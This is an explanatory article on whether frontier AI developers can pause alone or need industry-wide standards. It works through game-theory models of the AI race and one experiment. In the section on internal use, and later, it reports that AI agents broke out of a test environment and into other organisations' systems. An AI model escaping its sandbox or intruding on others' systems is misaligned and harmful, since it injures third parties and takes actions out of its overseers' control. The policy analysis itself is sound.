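# Pausing alone in the AI race, and whether industry-wide standards can take the place of individual restraint

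## What does it mean for an AI developer to pause, and who would have to?

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a stated activity: training a new model, using it inside the company that built it, or releasing it to customers. The pauses that matter most are those of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. In 2026 the heads of the largest frontier developers said publicly that the work should slow down, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow it. The signatories added that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. If every developer reasons this way, none will slow down, and several of the companies have asked for common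 rules for the whole industry instead.

### The developers and what they compete for

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, lists the four biggest laboratories as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, headed by Elon Musk). Meta, which makes the Muse models, ranks close behind. Axios reported that developers in China are closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

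Who would have to pause depends on how long the pause lasts. For a few weeks, the American companies might be enough, but a longer pause would also need Chinese developers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, meaning the time those projects would need to reach the American companies' present capability. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everybody, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

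These companies compete first of all for customers. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) treats this as a weak result in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI. If 45% growth in three months counts as weak, a company can lose its place in this market quickly.

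Developers also compete for computing power, and the contracts for it are very large. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceXAI is also one of Anthropic's rivals. To fund spending on this scale, developers compete for investors too. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought whichever of Anthropic and OpenAI listed its shares first might gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not want two such offerings at once. Anthropic listed first, in November 2026, and raised $81 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had warned in June that its lead could be fleeting, with Google planning to raise $80 billion for its own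 expansion.

Competition for staff can reward caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then took more interest in the practice. Competition for government favour usually discourages caution. The White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, and being on bad terms with its own government puts a developer's business at risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors.

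### Training, internal use and release

An AI developer that says it has paused may have stopped only one of several stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data, is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had stopped this stage for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned run remained on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Neither company stopped all training, and both continued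 smaller experiments.

Developers also use their own models to write code and run research, often long before any customer uses them. A pause in internal use stops some of that work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models on research machines where the models could execute code or reach the internet. It later let individual workloads resume after checking them. Anthropic adopted a narrower rule in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. This kind of pause is most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human guidance.

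Withholding a release is the most visible kind of pause and perhaps the least understood. It costs revenue immediately, but the developer can keep training the next model and use the withheld one to help. A training pause delays the next model but leaves existing products on sale. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that Anthropic released new Claude models in September and November, before and after it filed for a share sale, while outsiders could not observe the training run that was delayed. The three kinds of pause can overlap. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes Anthropic delaying pretraining, postponing the full internal use of one frontier model and suspending the general release of others.

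Amodei nonetheless calls pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay that announces the delay. The two positions are consistent because he postponed one training run but opposes halting the whole field. He advocates pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses "pacing" in the same sense, writing that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be.

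### Alone, on condition, or together

A unilateral pause is a pause by one developer that does not depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic's six-week pause and OpenAI's two-week pause both qualify.

A conditional commitment is a promise to pause or slow down only if named others do the same. In Fudan University's summary, one laboratory argues that a company that halts alone falls behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims, so the halt should be simultaneous across several countries and open to effective checks. The critic at Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind, arguing that the company would never have to honour it because some rival would always refuse.

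In a coordinated pause, several developers stop together when an agreed trigger is met. Conditional promises alone do not create one. If three companies each promise to stop once the other two have stopped, all three can keep their word and go on training indefinitely.

One company can hold several of these positions at once, which makes its statements hard to interpret. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone in September was letting outside evaluators in; slowing down always depended on others. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus the same way. Yet Anthropic also disclosed in that prospectus that it had already chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month. The most likely explanation is that a company with a lead of some months can pause for some weeks without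 losing it, and so doesn't need anyone's agreement.

### Rules about practice and rules about pace

People arguing over whether to slow AI development often confuse two kinds of shared rule. A practice standard governs how developers test, secure, audit or report. For example, each company would give a team of outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and employee-like access so that they could check its safety work. A developer could comply fully and still train models as fast as its chips allowed. A pace limit restricts how fast or how far capabilities may advance. Amodei has proposed one that would legally require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, regardless of the developer's safety record.

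In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Musk replied "Dario is right", but it was unclear what he had agreed to, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy. A company can gladly accept evaluators but fight a waiting period, and the headline will be the same as if it had accepted both.

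The line between the two kinds of rule is not always sharp. Practice standards take time and money to meet, so they also slow development, though nobody has chosen by how much. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. A rule can also belong to both kinds. OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*. The company also wants developers to show that adequate safeguards are in place before they pass successive thresholds of capability, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Under the threshold rule, a developer with its safeguards ready would only have to document them, while one without them would have to stop.

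### Why nobody wants to stop first

Suppose ten boats fish the same lake. An owner who takes an extra 100 kilos this year leaves fewer fish to breed, and next year's total catch falls by 200 kilos, or 20 for each boat. The owner gains 100, loses 20 and is better off. If all ten do it, each gains 100 and loses 200. An owner who holds back while the other nine do not still loses 180 and gains nothing. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would.

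The other nine owners lose 180 kilos to one owner's extra fishing. This loss is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision, so the decider has little reason to count it. An owner who keeps fishing hard while the rest hold back is a free rider, someone who benefits from the others' restraint without contributing any.

AI development has both a shared risk and room for a free rider. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models had done no harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer that kept training while its rivals paused would be the free rider, because it would benefit from the safer world and also gain their customers. The lake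 is simpler in one respect, because an owner can see the other boats, while a developer mostly cannot see what its rivals are training.

The argument against pausing alone runs as follows.

1. The danger from advanced AI depends on what all the frontier developers do.
2. A developer that pauses loses ground to the others.
3. Its rivals do not slow down when it does.
4. So its pause lowers the danger only a little, and costs it influence over the industry and its rules.
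5. Every developer can reason the same way.

The result is that nobody pauses, including developers who would all prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks of delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". Both companies have reason to describe their sacrifices as large, and neither has published a figure that would let anyone check. Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning of its announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence either way.

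Premise 3 overstates how certain it is whether rivals slow down. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* fits the premise well, but OpenAI paused again in September, and Anthropic delayed its training run in November. OpenAI also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, so a company deciding whether to pause must often guess whether the premise holds.

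Premise 1 is also empirical, but whether it holds depends on which danger one has in mind. A company that pauses because its agents might escape and attack other people's computers removes its own share of that risk, whatever the others do. But if the danger is that somebody will build a self-improving system before anyone can control it, a lone pause may change only who builds it first. Premise 4 has the same ambiguity and adds the claim that influence comes from being in front. Amodei concedes that his strategy of leading by example also works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to set an example draws its rivals into the race too.

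Premise 5 comes close to following logically from the other four, because none of them is specific to one company. Any excuse they provide for Anthropic also applies to OpenAI and Meta. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show that their appeals were a bid for rules that favour them. The five premises provide a reply, since a company could honestly want a slower race and still not slow down alone. But an insincere company could give the same reply, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge developers' sincerity.

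Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, when Amodei thought they made little sense because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time. He changed his mind in 2026, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems.

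## Why would each developer keep racing if all would prefer to slow down?

Whether a developer gains by racing depends on how dangerous the race is and on how much danger the developer adds by joining it. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and its rival gets 20. If there is a disaster, both get nothing.

Racing makes a disaster more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. Say the chance is 5% if both developers slow down, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. When both slow down, each can expect 95% of 50, or 47.5. A developer that races against a slower rival can expect 75% of 80, or 60, while the rival can expect 75% of 20, or 15. If both race, each can expect 60% of 50, or 30.

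If its rival slows down, a developer gets 60 by racing and 47.5 by slowing down too. If its rival races, it gets 30 by racing and 15 by slowing down. It therefore races, and so does its rival, which leaves each with 30 when both could have had 47.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, though both would rather slow down together than race each other.

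The prize can stay the same and the game will still change if racing becomes more dangerous.

| Chance of disaster if both slow / one races / both race | Both slow | One races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 25% / 40% | 47.5 each | 60 against 15 | 30 each | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5% / 50% / 70% | 47.5 each | 40 against 10 | 15 each | Do what the rival does |
| 5% / 50% / 90% | 47.5 each | 40 against 10 | 5 each | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

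The middle row is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each developer does best by matching its rival's choice to race or hold back, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. In the bottom row, a joint race is so dangerous that a developer does better to stay out even if its rival is racing.

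The payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma therefore imply that nobody will pause. In a stag hunt, this follows only if the developers don't trust each other, and with the payoffs in the bottom row it is false.

### Which game are the developers in?

People who favour racing usually assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies this assumption as central to their position and disputes it, partly by arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from the summer of 2026 by a philosophy teacher, calculates when the race stops being one. In its model, a side that builds superintelligence either controls it and wins, or fails to control it and dooms everyone. Joint restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss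 from doom. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size.

According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. But the formula also depends on how much each of them privately values winning. One reader objected that a leader might see rapid superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever, which would make W very large. The crossing point could then be well above 10%.

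The payoffs in the table also leave out harm to outsiders, since each developer loses only its share of the prize in a disaster. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing such harm.

A developer that counts this harm may face a different game. If each developer in the earlier prisoner's dilemma treats a disaster as a further loss of 80, slowing down together is worth 43.5 to each, while racing against a slower rival is worth only 40, so the game becomes a stag hunt. If the further loss is more than 100, slowing down is best whatever the rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when profit-maximising firms can restrain themselves over repeated play, and likewise finds that pacing becomes easier if the firms count any of society's losses as their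 own.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much bleaker result that developers race however large the harm from a catastrophe would be. In its model, a developer suffers the same harm whether its own system or its rival's goes wrong, so the size of the harm does not affect its choice. This reasoning works if the rival is certain to go ahead and a second racer adds nothing to the danger. It fails if the rival would also hold back, because a developer that raced would then be creating a danger that did not exist before.

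These examples all treat the competitors as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one ahead of the other, that either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Although the model is about governments, the asymmetry seems likely to apply to companies as well, so a leader that wants to pause may have more to fear from a desperate follower than from an equal.

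### What makes restraint more likely

Askell and colleagues describe two companies that can each "cooperate", by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, or "defect". Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else. Each company weighs its payoffs by the probability, p, that the other will cooperate. In the stag hunt above, slowing down is worth 47.5p + 10(1 − p) and racing is worth 40p + 15(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p exceeds 40%.

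Five factors make cooperation more likely. The figures in brackets are the stag-hunt payoffs that each factor would move.

- High trust: the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate.
- Shared upside: joint restraint is worth more to it (47.5).
- Low exposure: it loses less if it holds back alone (10).
- Low advantage: it gains less by racing alone (40).
- Shared downside: a joint race is worth less to it (15).

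Small changes in these payoffs can greatly change how confident a developer must be in its rival before slowing down. If some customers stayed loyal to a developer that slowed down alone, so that it kept 13 instead of 10, it would need to be only 21% confident that its rival would slow down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough unless the payoffs change first, because racing has the higher payoff even for a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint. If customers turned against a lone racer and cut its payoff from 60 to 45, slowing down would become the best reply to a rival that slows down, but the developer would need to be 86% sure that its rival would do so.

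Trust is also self-reinforcing, because a company that shows more trust in a rival gives the rival reason to trust it in return. Distrust grows the same way, so Askell and colleagues want companies to be open about their intentions and actions.

Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible explanation, according to Askell and colleagues, is that companies in established industries bear more of the losses from their own failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers' choices together raise the minimum level of safety to one that regulators and consumers generally accept.

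These pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed what any company or insurer could pay, and beyond that point greater harm does not make the threat of a lawsuit a stronger deterrent. A developer that made a sudden leap in capability could gain a decisive advantage before customers or courts could react.

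Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is smaller if being first is worth little, and they cite research arguing that companies that enter a market late often do better. Frontier developers have since committed large sums to computing power, which suggests they don't expect this to be true of AI.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

When several companies are close behind the leader, each has more reason to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical account of why. Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

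Success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also takes a slightly bigger risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, each would have won anyway only one time in n, so a team with many rivals has less to lose by taking risks. Balancing the two effects gives a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and μ is the range over which capabilities vary. When μ is large, skill matters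 more than risk-taking, so teams are more careful.

The table below shows the chance of disaster for teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding rivals raises the danger in every row. Reducing enmity lowers it a great deal. For example, halving enmity cuts the 60% in the top row to 20%.

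More competitors can make a race safer in one situation, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them will win. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. In a newer model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), however, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in that model race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

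More surprisingly, teams that know nothing about capability are the safest, although the order of the other two rows can reverse when enmity is low. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, so only a team far ahead can be fully careful. This fits the position of the American developers, whose short leads allow only short pauses.

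The result concerns knowledge of how capable the teams are, so it doesn't imply that developers should keep everything secret. Askell and colleagues want developers to know more about how careful their rivals are, since a company that can see its rival taking precautions has more reason to take its own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach. But a company that visits a rival's offices to check its precautions might also learn how capable the rival is.

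### Short races and long ones

AI companies sell new models every few months, so a race with one finish line describes them poorly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, with some income in every round and a large prize at the end. Some players always develop safely, some always develop unsafely, and some start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe players may lose everything in a setback, and somebody may also expose them in any round. Over time, players tend to imitate whoever earns more.

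When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else, and conditional players do no better than those who are always safe. Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If the risk of a setback is below 33%, all developers earn more if they are all unsafe. Between 33% and 78%, they would all earn more by being safe, but unsafe play still spreads. Above 78%, safe play spreads on its own.

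These thresholds come from four payoffs, which leave out the income from each round and count only the prize per unit of time, scaled so that two safe players get 1 each. A safe player who meets an unsafe one loses the prize and gets 0. Without setbacks, two unsafe players would get 1.5 each because they finish sooner, and an unsafe player facing a safe one would get 3. A 60% risk of a setback lowers these two payoffs to 0.6 and 1.2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

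With a 70% risk, the payoffs for unsafe play fall to 0.45 and 0.9, and the game becomes a stag hunt, since a player facing a safe rival now does better to be safe as well. Unsafe play still spreads, because against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it averages about 0.68 and safe play only 0.5. So developers can end up racing even in a stag hunt, without any ill will, because racing is the better bet against a rival whose intentions they don't know.

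Han and colleagues also show that this problem arises under a wider range of conditions when there are more competitors. In a short race with many teams, there are no conditions under which safety spreads by itself, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and safe and conditional players usually prevail. Han and colleagues find conditions in which players are too careful, and recommend encouraging them to take risks. But their measure of "social welfare" is the average payoff of the racers. It excludes people outside the race, so it is a poor guide to how much risk the public should accept.

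Frontier AI could be a long race or a short one. A company with revenue like Anthropic's earns a lot in every round. If it also believes that the first self-improving system will decide the race for good, it will act as if the race were short, whether or not that belief is true.

### How people behave in an experimental race

The models assume that players know their payoffs and respond to them consistently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tests how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online, paired them up and asked each to play a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 of them.

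In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2. A winner who had played unsafely might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

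Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the average rate of unsafe play was 56% in both groups. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, the rate was 64%, higher by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how they would play, but it did not.

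The clearest pattern came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing these results. People whose opponent had just played unsafely had roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times the odds of playing unsafely themselves. This is what one would expect in a stag hunt, and the game is a stag hunt at maximum risks of 60% and 90% if players never change their choice. At 60%, two players who always play safely can expect 59 points each, and two who always play unsafely can expect 27 each. If one always plays safely and the other always plays unsafely, the safe player can expect 5 points and the unsafe player 49. But participants could change their choice, and one who played unsafely once and safely from then on would beat a consistently safe rival by half a step at little risk.

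The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, each extra step of lead cut the odds of unsafe play by about a quarter when both players had just been safe, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. In another version, the p-value was 0.113. Among players who had just played unsafely, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In the type of analysis planned in advance, even the response to opponents narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.057.

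The experiment offers some support for the idea that racing is contagious, but it is weak evidence about companies. Every participant faced a rival under the same rules, so the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. Unsafe play also earned more in every round, which might explain much of why participants chose it. Participants saw their opponent's last move, while a developer often has to guess at its rivals' precautions. Only winners could suffer a setback, so participants who fell behind were safe from it, whereas a developer that slows down remains exposed to whatever its rivals build.

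## Can rivals hold back without an agreement?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, indicated in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange. But developers might not need an agreement if each could see what its rivals were doing and react to it. A company that speeds up today may face faster rivals for years, and that prospect could be enough to restrain it. Economists call this restraint tacit because nobody promises anything.

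The same two economists look for the conditions under which tacit restraint works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a working paper from September 2026.

### Two firms and a rising threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so racing for a year adds one unit and pausing leaves it unchanged.

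A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle at a given moment. It rises steadily, but more slowly than a racing firm advances. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The other firm's capability doesn't affect the danger. Pausing above the threshold leaves the existing models in place, so the firms remain exposed until safety work catches up.

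| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| g | Speed at which the safety threshold rises (racing speed is 1) | 0.5 |
| α (alpha) | Yearly growth in a firm's profit from its own racing | 0.5 |
| β (beta) | Yearly rate at which its rival's racing shrinks that profit | 0.3 |
| r | Discount rate, at which future profit loses value to the firm | 0.3 |
| λ (lambda) | Hazard, the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold | 0.05 to 0.3 |

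The values are only illustrative. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by α − β, or 0.2 a year. If both pace, moving exactly as fast as the threshold, each one's profit grows by half that. In the full model, the hazard can rise with distance above the threshold, but the example keeps it constant.

### What the race is worth to the firms

Suppose a firm now earns a profit of 1 a year. If the profit grows steadily and faces a steady risk of ending (the hazard), the whole stream is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate + hazard). Two firms that start level at the threshold and pace forever are each worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. If they race forever, each is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + λ) = 1/(0.1 + λ).

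| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Only racing |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Only pacing |

When the hazard is below 0.1, both firms prefer the race. A hazard of 0.05 means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years, yet racing is worth a third more to each firm than pacing. Since both firms are getting what they want, they have no collective action problem, and more trust between them would not slow them down. Their conflict is with the public, which would suffer harms that don't show up in either firm's profits.

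Comparing 5 with 3.3 shows only which joint outcome the firms would prefer. The last column of the table shows which outcomes are equilibria.

### Why firms can race when both would rather pace

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives two cutoffs for the hazard. Permanent pacing from a level start cannot be an equilibrium if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 in the example. Universal racing cannot be an equilibrium if the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example. Between the two cutoffs, both are possible equilibria. These results are for strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, not on how they got there.

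The lower cutoff is also the point where the firms are indifferent between the two joint outcomes. A firm that starts level and races forever can never fall behind, so it gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does. If that value is 6.7, the firm will not accept 5.

When the hazard is above 0.1, pacing can hold because a firm that breaks away gains no useful lead. Its rival sees it pull ahead and immediately starts racing too. At a hazard of 0.2, a firm that breaks away ends up with about 3.3 when it could have had 5.

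But racing can also persist when the hazard is 0.2. Suppose a firm at the threshold has a small lead over a rival that will race no matter what. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α, or 0.25 a year, in profit growth. Slowing is therefore worthwhile when the hazard is 0.3 but not when it is 0.2.

The cutoffs differ because a firm that slows down loses α from its own slower progress but gets back β only if its rival slows down too. The fiercer the rivalry, the wider the range in which firms can become trapped in a race they both dislike. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.1, the joint values in the table would be the same, but the upper cutoff would fall to 0.15. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.2 would then no longer risk getting stuck.

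Between the cutoffs, the developers are in something like a stag hunt played continuously, and the model doesn't predict which outcome they will reach. It shows that restraint without an agreement is possible there, but not that it is likely.

### The leader has to give up its lead

When one firm is ahead, the strategy that sustains pacing is for the follower to race until it draws level and for the leader to slow down and let it catch up, provided that the leader is better off doing so than staying in front. Once they are level, both move at the speed of the threshold.

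The strategy for restraint has the follower race to catch up, which is harmless in the model because only the leader's capability creates danger. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer, which would make waiting less attractive.

Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects fits this pattern until the Chinese projects catch up. After that, the strategy requires those projects to slow down too. If they don't, the American companies have used up their lead for a short period of safety.

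*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes an example of such a failure. The leader starts at the threshold, 0.1 units ahead, and faces a rival that will never slow down. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races, though the failed attempt would have reduced its payoff by only 1.5%. The loss depends on the numbers chosen, but a leader that was unsure about its rival might consider this a small loss for finding out whether the rival would slow down.

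Even firms that would have paused at the threshold may not pause once they are well past it. With the values in the table and a hazard of 0.2, two equally advanced firms already above the threshold will pause only if safety work can catch up within about 1.6 years. If it needs longer, they do better to race, because they would still face the danger during a pause but get no growth in return.

### Relying on a rival's wish to survive

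Firms can also base their choices on what has happened before. In a grim trigger strategy, each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever once either stops pacing. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that this threat can sustain pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as a joint race. The threat is credible because, once both are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone. But if a company mistook a rival's routine upgrade for a breakaway, it would start a race that never ended.

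Rivals might hold back even without threats. Suppose two firms are level at the threshold and one stops. The other is now alone in front and decides how much danger both will face. Any disaster would end its own profits too, so its wish to avoid one also protects the firm that stopped. The stopped firm can therefore count on a minimum payoff without a promise from anyone.

The proof works backwards from a later moment when the firms are level and each can guarantee itself at least the racing value. At an earlier moment, a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's interest in surviving until then, which raises the value the firm can guarantee itself. Repeating this step with the roles reversed raises the guarantee again, until it settles at a floor. No equilibrium can leave the firms with less than this floor, which limits the chance of disaster by any given date.

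The argument weakens the claim that pausing just lets a reckless rival win. But it doesn't imply that the rival will stop, and perpetual racing is still an equilibrium between the two cutoffs. The limit on disaster also requires a discount rate above α and a threshold that rises at more than half of racing speed, and the worked example meets neither condition.

One firm's caution can also spread to its rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If a company convincingly commits to moving more carefully, its competitors should slow down in response, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. This depends heavily on the commitment being convincing, and a company that can restart its training run next month has not committed to much.

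Tacit cooperation isn't necessarily safe, either. For some values between the cutoffs, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds an equilibrium that leaves both firms better off than pacing does. In it, one firm takes a turn at risky development, and the other gets its turn much later. Firms that have learned to trust each other could therefore use that trust to take more risk than pacing allows.

### When progress is hidden

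So far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. Real developers often have models that nobody outside the company has seen. The last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore adds a delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival cannot see the capability until it is deployed.

A firm can now race for L years before its rival finds out. By then, it has gained a lead of L(1 − g), so a longer delay makes cheating more rewarding. A delay of one year gives the firm a lead worth half a year of racing. The rival can race in response, but neither firm can go faster than 1, so it can't close the gap unless the leader slows down.

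The delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. With the values in the table and a hazard of 0.2, pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.6 years. With a hazard of 0.11, just above the lower cutoff, it can survive only about four months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, and it fails even with no delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

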